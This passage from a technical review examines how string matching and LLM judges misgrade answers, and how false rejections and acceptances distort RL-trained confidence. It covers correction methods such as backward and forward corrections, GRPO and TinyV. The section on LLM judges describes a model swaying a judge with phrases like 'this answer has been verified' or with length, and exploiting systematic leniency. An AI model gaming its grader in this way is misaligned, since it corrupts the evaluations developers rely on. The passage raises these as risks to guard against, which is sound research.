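Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the judge on two. In a second check, the judge graded 1,000 answers from a person. It marked 944 correct and 56 incorrect, but the researchers found that 15 of the 56 were right. If the 944 were all right, the judge rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, so *e* was about 1.6%. Yet 27% of the rejected answers were correct, because the person made so few real mistakes. The researchers didn't look for false acceptances in this check, so it gives no estimate of *f*.

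A year later, in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the prompt and cut the dataset to 1,000 questions. To find weak points, they had the judge grade each response 10 times with its randomness turned up, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The judge graded approximate numbers, vague refusals, and long answers with extra information inconsistently. The table shows the main changes.

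| Issue | 2024 prompt | 2025 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Must agree with the reference to its last significant figure | Must fall in a range stored with the reference |
| Extra detail | Must not contradict the reference | Must not contradict the reference, but otherwise ignored, including corrections to the question |
| Several candidates, none chosen | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Several candidates, the right one finally chosen | Correct only if the response contains no incorrect information | Correct |

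The old rule for numbers was hard to apply, and one of the 2024 prompt's examples breaks it. The prompt lists "1.75" as a correct answer when the reference is "1.73 m". The example is meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, but the answer's last digit is wrong.

The new ranges depend on the size of the number. Counts up to 50 must be exact. Numbers from 51 to 10,000 usually get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions remaining at that stage. That is equivalent to about 20 more correct answers, even though only about 200 of the questions had numerical answers.

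Ranges also accept some wrong answers. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and the accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model that guessed 2.1 million would pass. This is reasonable for testing whether a model roughly knows a figure, but a model trained on such grades would learn to state the probability that its answer is close, not that it is exact.

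The change in how the prompt grades lists of candidate answers matters if a developer uses the prompt in training. Under a reward like TruthRL's, a list with no final choice would score 0, the same as "I don't know", whereas with the old prompt the model would have lost a point. Containment grading lets a model earn credit just by listing guesses, but neither prompt does.

Haas and colleagues don't report how often the revised judge agrees with people. The research organisation Epoch AI nevertheless uses their prompt to grade models on its benchmark page, *SimpleQA Verified*.

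### How often judges agree with people

An early study of judges shows why overall agreement can mislead. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the EVOUNA dataset by manually grading five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from NQ-open and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They compared these grades with string matching and with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-3.5. String matching required an exact match for FiD, a retrieval system that gives short answers. For the other four systems, which were chatbots and language models, the response only had to contain a reference answer.

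The table gives error rates on the NQ-open questions, calculated from the published results.

| Answers graded | String matching, *e* | String matching, *f* | GPT-3.5 judge, *e* | GPT-3.5 judge, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 15% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Bing Chat | 20% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| All five systems | 20% | 4% | 20% | 12% |

On FiD's short answers, the judge rejected fewer correct answers than exact match but accepted many more wrong ones. On Bing Chat's long answers, it rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than containment did. The judge put Bing Chat's accuracy at 54%, while people put it at about 80%.

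One of its false acceptances was an answer naming Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, when the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the reference. False acceptances like this could be especially harmful in training if the judge and the model tend to make the same factual errors, because the judge would then mark the model's most confident mistakes as correct.

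GPT-3.5 is out of date, and later judges such as GPT-4 and the SimpleQA judge have done much better. But few studies report *e* and *f* separately. *VisualNeedle* is a partial exception. Its grader made very few false rejections, so nearly all of the grader's errors made the model look better than it was.

### Equivalent, alternative and overinclusive answers

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show why an answer differs from the reference. Yotkova and colleagues instead sort answers into eight classes. They gave three models 1,000 questions from multiple-choice science and general-knowledge tests, with the options removed, and human annotators classified the responses.

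| Class | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Repeats the reference | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | A different right answer | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with accurate extra detail | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only some of what the question asks for | 37 | 251 | 73 |
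| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with a false addition | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | Wrong in some other way | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question | 6 | 3 | 8 |

If we count the first two classes and the two middle ones (alternative-correct and overinclusive-valid) as correct, GPT-4o gave 827 correct answers, of which only 111 repeated the reference. A grader that accepted only exact answers would mark 87% of these correct answers wrong (*e* = 87%). The rate would be 84% for Gemini and 94% for Qwen. Trivia questions would probably produce lower rates, because a multiple-choice question often has many reasonable answers when the options are removed.

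A judge that checks only whether an answer means the same as the reference would reject every alternative-correct answer, even if it made no mistakes about meaning. It would accept all the exact, equivalent and overinclusive-valid answers but still reject 28% of GPT-4o's correct answers, 19% of Gemini's and 30% of Qwen's. To accept the alternatives, a judge needs knowledge of the subject or a way to look it up, and a judge that departs from the reference can also accept wrong answers, as in the West Bengal example.

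Yotkova and colleagues tested this difficulty with CAP, their own automatic metric. CAP turns the reference and the answer into full statements and estimates whether each follows from the other. For GPT-4o, equivalent answers scored 79 out of 100 on average, alternative-correct ones 32 and invalid ones 26. For Gemini, alternative-correct answers scored 27, lower than the 39 for invalid ones. The study didn't test LLM judges in this way, so it doesn't show how often they accept good alternatives.

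False additions were rare here, at most 16 in a thousand answers. Many would pass under the 2025 SimpleQA prompt, because the judge ignores extra claims unless they contradict the reference. A user who sees high stated confidence next to a long answer may assume it covers every claim, but training tied that confidence only to the part that answers the question.

### What false acceptances do to confidence

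False acceptances raise the confidence that training rewards. If a judge rejects no true answers, the formula for *a* reduces to

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If an answer has a 50% chance of being true, and the judge accepts every true answer and 20% of false ones, the chance that it accepts this answer is *a* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A model trained with the Brier score therefore does best by stating a confidence of 0.6. The table compares this error with the opposite one, rejecting true answers.

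| Chance that the answer is true | Trained confidence, *e* = 0 and *f* = 0.2 | Trained confidence, *e* = 0.2 and *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

A lenient judge is most harmful on hard questions, where more of the answers are false, whereas a strict matcher is most harmful on easy ones. Replacing exact match with a judge could therefore improve calibration on TriviaQA and worsen it on SimpleQA, even if the judge's error rates were the same on both.

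Leniency also encourages guessing. Under TruthRL's reward, answering is normally worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, but an *f* of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 37.5%. Strict string matching probably discouraged guessing in the TruthRL experiment.

These calculations assume that the judge accepts all false answers equally often. If the judge tends to accept a particular kind, such as dates that are off by a day, a model can learn to be highly confident in that kind of answer. Reinforcement learning would also make such answers more common if it rewarded the answer as well as the confidence.

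### Is overconfidence worse than underconfidence?

It depends on how someone uses the number. The score that penalizes wrong answers, used earlier to work out when a model should abstain, also helps to compare the two. An answer is worth using if it is at least 50% likely to be true when the penalty is 1, or at least 90% likely when the penalty is 9.

Suppose a program uses an answer only when the model's stated confidence reaches that level. The table gives the program's maximum average loss per question from errors in that confidence.

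| Penalty | Confidence needed | Overconfident model (*f* = 0.2, *e* = 0) | Underconfident model (*e* = 0.2, *f* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.25 points | 1 point |

With the mild penalty, underconfidence and overconfidence have equal worst-case losses. With the severe penalty, underconfidence causes a larger loss. Confidence never exceeds 0.8 under the strict grader, so the program discards every answer, even those certain to be true. The overconfident model only makes the program use a few extra answers, each with a chance of being true between 87.5% and 90%.

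The result changes if false acceptances are concentrated in certain kinds of answers. If a judge accepts 80% of near-miss dates, a model guessing between the correct date and a near miss has a 50% chance of being right but will be trained to state 0.9 confidence. The program would then use the answer and lose 4 points on average. The loss from underconfidence on a single answer is smaller, since discarding a correct answer forgoes at most 1 point.

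The score also treats a discarded answer as worth nothing. Overconfidence is usually worse for someone who can check answers quickly. A lawyer who can check a citation in a minute loses only that minute when the model is underconfident, but could face serious consequences for relying on a false citation. Underconfidence matters more where checking is slow or impossible, or where a system sends every doubtful answer to a small team of reviewers. If most answers fall below the cutoff, the reviewers spend their time on correct answers and have less left for the mistakes.

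### The case for strict matching

String matching is much faster and cheaper than grading with GPT-4. In tests by Li and colleagues, exact match graded 10,000 answers in about three seconds on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took two hours and 20 minutes and cost about $120. At that 2024 price, using GPT-4 for the 640,000 grades in one pass through RLCR's HotpotQA training data would have cost about $7,700. Smaller judges may be cheaper, but they can also be slow and unreliable. Prometheus 2, an open model designed for grading, took almost 19 hours to grade 10,000 answers on one graphics card, and sometimes marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No".

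Anyone with the code and the reference answers can also reproduce exact match's verdicts, while an LLM judge's verdicts can change with its prompt or when a company updates the model. In EVOUNA, GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging Bing Chat's answers ranged from 56% to 80% when only the instructions changed. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on those long answers but lowered it on FiD's short ones.

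A model could also influence an LLM judge with words that don't change its answer. If it adds "this answer has been verified" to its response, exact match rejects the response because of the extra words, but a judge could be swayed by them. Yotkova and colleagues list a known preference for longer answers among the weaknesses of LLM judges. Even a small weakness could matter during reinforcement learning, because a model produces many thousands of answers and repeats whatever earns a reward. Developers can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the final answer and limiting its length, as long as the answer remains clear without the rest of the response.

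These advantages matter most when *e* is low, for instance when the questions ask for a single year and the model reliably gives only the year. They matter much less when strict grading rejects a large share of correct answers, because a grader that is cheap to run and repeatable then makes the same mistakes throughout training.

### Using a judge only for rejected answers

A developer can keep some of both advantages by running the string matcher first and sending only the answers it rejects to a judge. *VisualNeedle* and several other recent projects grade this way. The combined grader wrongly rejects a correct answer only when both steps do, so its *e* is the matcher's *e* multiplied by the share of the matcher's false rejections that the judge upholds. That share can be higher than the judge's usual error rate, because the answers that fail to match include the hardest ones. In the 2023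 study by Kamalloo and colleagues, GPT-4 upheld 28% of exact match's false rejections.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct. The matcher accepts 525 of them and no wrong answers, so its *e* is 25%. The judge then reviews the 475 answers the matcher rejected, 175 of which are correct. If it wrongly upholds 28% of those 175 rejections, 49 correct answers stay rejected and *e* falls to 7%. If it also accepts 10% of the 300 wrong answers, the combined grader accepts 651 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. That total of 681 is close to the 700 that are correct, and it takes fewer than half as many judge calls as judging every answer. The savings are smaller on harder questions, because the matcher rejects more answers.

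The first step does not reduce false acceptances. Almost every wrong answer fails to match and goes to the judge, so the combined *f* is at least as high as the judge's own *f* on those answers. A stricter prompt or a second judge could lower *f*, but would probably also reject more correct answers.

Models trained this way would still have some incentive to use standard wording, because an answer that matches the reference is certain to pass, while a reworded one passes only if the judge accepts it. This incentive should be weaker than under exact match alone, but none of the training studies discussed here measured it.

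Someone checking such a grader by hand should sample the answers the judge restored, because the false acceptances are concentrated there. In the example, 30 of the 156 restored answers are wrong, or 19%. Only about 4% of all 681 accepted answers are wrong, so checkers sampling from the full set would have to read more than four times as many answers to find the same number of mistakes.

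## Can training be corrected for a known rejection rate?

Training can be partly corrected for a known rejection rate. If a grader rejects all correct answers equally often, a developer who knows that rate can recover the right confidence with simple algebra or correct the reward during training. But string matching rejects some wordings far more often than others, so a single correction makes some answers overconfident and leaves others underconfident. Researchers have tested reward corrections mainly on mathematics, where the corrections usually raised accuracy by a few points. No one appears to have tested them on a reward that scores stated confidence.

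### Correcting the confidence after training

A model that has learned to state *q* = *a* reports the chance that the grader will accept its answer. Solving the formula for *a* gives the chance that the answer is true:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *e* − *f*)

With *e* = 0.3 and *f* = 0, a stated confidence of 0.63 becomes 0.63/0.7 = 0.9, the right figure in the earlier example. The result depends heavily on the estimate of *e*. An estimate of 0.2 would give 0.79, and an estimate of 0.4 would give 1.05, which isn't a valid probability. Hand grading 300 true answers would estimate *e* with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. An error of that size would change the corrected confidence to 0.87 or 0.94, depending on its direction.

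The formula fails if the rejection rate depends on wording. In the earlier example, the model's answers are 90% likely to be true in either of two forms, but the grader rejects 5% of true answers in the standard form and 55% in the unusual one.

| Form of the answer | Stated confidence | Corrected with the average rate, 0.3 | Corrected with the form's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.855 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
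| Unusual | 0.405 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The average of 1.22 and 0.58 is 0.9, so the global correction matches the model's overall accuracy, but it gives the wrong confidence for every individual answer. It also doesn't change the ranking of answers, because it divides every confidence by the same number. A standard answer with a 50% chance of being true still ranks above an unusual one with a 90% chance (0.68 versus 0.58).

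Using a separate rejection rate for each form of answer works in the example because there are only two forms and both rates are known. Real answers include aliases, dates, ranges and full sentences, and each form would need its own hand-graded sample to estimate the rate and a program to recognise the form. If the grader rejects every answer in some form, the model learns to state a confidence of 0 for all of them, and no formula can recover which ones were likely to be true.

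Adjusting the model's stated confidence after training also can't restore an answer that the model dropped in favor of one with a name that is easier to match, or make it answer questions it has learned to decline. Those problems have to be fixed during training.

### The backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues derive two corrections for training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction applies the formula above to each grade:

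corrected grade = (grade − *f*) / (1 − *e* − *f*)

In their main simulation, *e* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, so an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of true answers, so true answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of false answers, so false answers average 0. Each true answer that the grader rejects still gets −0.14. The correction makes up for these errors only on average, by giving accepted true answers more than 1.

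This method requires both error rates, *e* and *f*, and divides by a number that shrinks as they grow. If they add up to 0.9, changing a single verdict moves the corrected grade by 10 points, and training becomes erratic.

The forward correction needs only *e*. It weights each response's effect on the model by *e* if the response is accepted and *e* − 1 if it is rejected. With the same error rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. True answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages them directly. False answers get an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so training makes them less likely, which makes true answers more likely. The false-acceptance rate affects only how quickly this happens.

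Both derivations assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is true. Cai and colleagues show that if this assumption is false, the correction leaves a bias equal to the covariance, among equally true answers, between the weight and the direction in which a response pushes the model. For example, if the grader tends to reject full sentences, the corrected update still pushes the model away from full sentences. When superficial features predict the verdict, they recommend a better grader or rates that vary by answer.

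### Why GRPO cancels a simple correction

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same backward formula and studies how it interacts with group-based training. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the correction. Suppose the grader accepts three of eight responses. GRPO turns their grades into 1.29 for each accepted response and −0.77 for each rejected one. If a developer first raises the accepted grades from 1 to 1.43, the average and the standard deviation rise in proportion, and the results are still 1.29 and −0.77.

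Cai and colleagues avoid this by passing the corrected values straight to the update and scaling them by a fixed or slowly changing number. El Mansouri and colleagues mostly use Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. For ordinary GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free grades would have.

When grading errors don't depend on how an answer is worded, the uncorrected update still points in the right direction on average. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under Dr. GRPO the errors multiply this update by 1 − *e* − *f*, or 0.7 in the example. Without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the weaker signal would only slow training. Developers usually add such a penalty, and if its size is fixed, a weaker reward also leads to lower final accuracy.

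The forward weights are the ordinary grade minus the constant 1 − *e*, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the effect of *e* to practical details such as limits on step size. This may be why their forward correction gave similar results when they supplied any rate from 0.1 to 0.3, although the true rate was 0.2. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

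### Estimating the rejection rate through appeals

A simulation comes with known error rates, but a real grader doesn't. Cai and colleagues estimate *e* throughout training by letting a small language model hear appeals against the rule-based grader:

1. The rule-based grader marks a batch of responses.
2. The program sends a random 10% of the rejected ones to the small model.
3. It multiplies the number of overturned rejections by ten to estimate the total number of false rejections.
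4. It divides that total by itself plus the number of accepted responses, which gives *e* if every accepted response is true.
5. It averages the result with earlier estimates, giving the new one a weight of 10%.

Suppose the grader accepts 400 responses and rejects 620. The small model reviews 62 of the rejected ones and overturns 12, which implies about 120 false rejections and an *e* of 120/520, or 23%. This method can track *e* as the trained model's wording changes, which a measurement before training can't do. But the small model's mistakes affect the estimate. If it also accepts 5 incorrect answers among the 62, the estimate rises to 30%.

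Such mistakes may be common. Cai and colleagues found that an LLM verifier mislabelled about half of a set of 500 answers, wrongly accepting 168 and wrongly rejecting 81, while the rule-based grader mislabelled 52 of the same answers. They don't say that this is the verifier used for the appeals.

### Results on mathematics

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a real rule-based grader. The table gives average accuracy on six tests. In the "appeals only" column, the only change was that overturned rejections counted as correct.

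| Model | Rule-based grader | LLM judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the rule-based grader. Replacing the grader with a judge lowered accuracy for every model. Appeals alone helped only one of the four models. They should have made the labels more accurate, so this again suggests that the small model accepted many wrong answers. The appeals required only about 8,000 calls for the smaller Qwen model's whole run.

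One simulation in the same paper resembles the wording problem, because the grader's errors depended partly on how an answer was written. The grader accepted 20% of incorrect answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format, but 45% of those in risky formats, such as decimals or answers outside the answer box. A hash of the source, reference and response determined each error, so the same response always got the same verdict, as with a string matcher. Training without correction lowered the model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

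This is encouraging for accuracy, even though the errors broke the method's main assumption. It doesn't contradict the example of 1.22 and 0.58. A model can raise its accuracy by moving toward the standard format, and in mathematics that does no harm if the value is the same. The simulation didn't test whether the model would be equally confident in equally true answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues used smaller models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They graded answers with reward models, language models trained to score responses, and measured the error rates on 20% of the training problems. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had error rates similar to a string matcher's, with an *e* of 39.2% and an *f* of 2.0%. Correcting for these rates under Dr. GRPO raised Llama 3.2 1B from 52.5% to 59.2% and Qwen3 0.6B from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, where another reward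 model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Some of these gains may be due to chance. In one comparison under ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the grades but kept the usual division. According to their algebra, this should have had no effect, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The drop of nearly 4 points is larger than several of the reported improvements. *Checking the Checkers* lists the paper among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

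Their way of measuring *e* also wouldn't work for exact match. They tested the reward models on the dataset's correct solutions and on incorrect copies made by altering the numbers. Exact match accepts every reference answer by definition, so the same test would give an *e* of 0. Measuring *e* for exact match requires a sample of the model's own answers.

### TinyV

The small model that rechecks rejected answers in the work by Cai and colleagues comes from *TinyV* (2025), which tried to fix individual grades instead of correcting for an average rate. It has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half incorrect, drawn from real false rejections and from rewrites by a larger model. While another model is being trained, it reviews every answer that the rule-based grader rejects, using the question and the reference to classify the answer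 as correct or incorrect.

TinyV's developers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems chosen because they had produced false rejections. Average accuracy on four tests was 54.5% with TinyV added, compared with 51.8% with the rule-based grader alone, and training took 6% longer. Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the developers had picked because their answers are hard to check. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while changes on the other three tests ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.0. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary training problems, where the rule-based grader makes fewer mistakes.

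*TinyV* also reports that false rejections made up about 20% of responses on average in the rule-based run. Early in training, the grader marked every response wrong for half of the questions, while two larger language models did so for only 35%. A plain correctness reward teaches the model nothing when every response is marked wrong, so false rejections kept it from learning from many of the hardest questions.

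Reviewing individual answers can handle errors that depend on wording, which correcting for an average rate can't. But it also raises *f*, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that TinyV's developers didn't report its false-acceptance rate during training.

### Names, dates and phrases

The correction formulas aren't specific to mathematics, so they would apply unchanged to trivia. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) already uses a similar formula for agents that operate a computer, where a judge decides from the screen whether the agent finished its task. The measured gains are less likely to carry over to trivia.

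A grader can often calculate that a fraction equals a decimal, but to accept "Joe Robbie Stadium" for "Sun Life Stadium", it needs information that they are the same place. TinyV was trained on mathematics problems, so a version for trivia would need examples of aliases, dates and levels of detail. It would also need a source of facts for questions with several right answers.

The errors in trivia also depend on the dataset's reference lists. A grader may accept every spelling of one name and only one spelling of another, so *e* varies by question as well as by form. The problem is worse when a stored reference is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

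### Applying a correction to stated confidence

A grader that is good enough for training a model to answer correctly can still ruin its stated confidence. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports simulated errors in grading computer programs. The best test score was 0.892 with both error rates at 0.05 and 0.896 with *e* raised to 0.5. Most settings had only one run, but random false rejections evidently did little harm. The grader still accepted true answers more often than false ones, so better answers kept earning more reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures this advantage as the acceptance rate for true answers minus the rate for false ones, which is 1 − *e* − *f*. A confidence reward depends on the acceptance rate itself, so training with the same grader would halve a model's confidence in an answer that is certain to be true.

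RLCR's reward can take the backward correction, at least on paper. A grade of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the reward simplifies:

grade − (*q* − grade)² = 2*q* × grade − *q*²

Putting the corrected grade into the right-hand side gives an average reward of 2*qp* − *q*², or *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when the stated confidence *q* is *p*, instead of *a*. In the example with *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.3, stating 0.9 gives an average reward of 0.81, and stating 0.63 gives 0.74.

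The order of these steps matters because corrected grades don't equal their own squares, so putting them into the left-hand side gives a different reward. The best confidence is still *p*, but with *f* = 0 the average reward for an answer falls by *pe*/(1 − *e*). At *e* = 0.3, any answer with less than about a 43% chance of being true gets a lower average reward than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

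The same correction would restore the threshold for abstaining. Under TruthRL's reward with *e* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, an accepted answer would earn 3 points instead of 1, and a rejected one would still lose 1. An answer certain to be true would average 1 point instead of 0, so answering would again score higher than abstaining.

With rejection rates of 0.05 and 0.55, one global correction would raise confidence to the maximum of 1 for standard answers and to 0.58 for unusual ones. The gap in average reward between the two forms would grow from 0.57 to 1.11, nearly doubling the incentive to use standard wording. All of these results are derived mathematically, and none has been tested in an experiment. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rewards more detailed than right or wrong to future work, and *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of grading errors, describes no test on stated confidence.

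### An experiment that would test it

The test needs trivia questions with grades that are close to the truth, for instance from full alias lists, a strong judge and human checks. Researchers could then add errors of known size:

1. Fix a set of answers, half in a standard form and half in an unusual one, and train only the confidence. This keeps the wording from changing during the test.
2. In one condition, reject 30% of true answers regardless of form. In another, reject 5% of the standard ones and 55% of the unusual ones. Each answer should always get the same verdict, as it would from a string matcher.
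3. Train separate copies of the model with accurate grades, uncorrected grades, one global correction and a correction for each form. Repeat each with several random seeds.
4. Test on new questions, and have people who can look up facts grade the answers without seeing the model's confidence.

For answers that are 90% likely to be true, the formulas predict these stated confidences:

| Training | Same rate for both forms | Different rates: standard form | Different rates: unusual form |
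|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate grades | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uncorrected grades | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| One global correction | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| A correction for each form | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The predictions for different rates assume that the model can tell the two forms apart. If it can't, it should state a confidence of about 0.63 for both forms without correction and 0.90 with the global correction, which would then be good enough.

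A second stage would replace the simulated errors with exact match and let training change the answers too. It should include a grader that sends rejected answers to a small judge, as TinyV does, because that is the main practical alternative. Researchers would then need to measure the model's confidence, the wording and length of its answers, and how often it declines to answer. They would also need to re-estimate *e* during training, since a model that learns the standard wording needs a smaller correction by the end.
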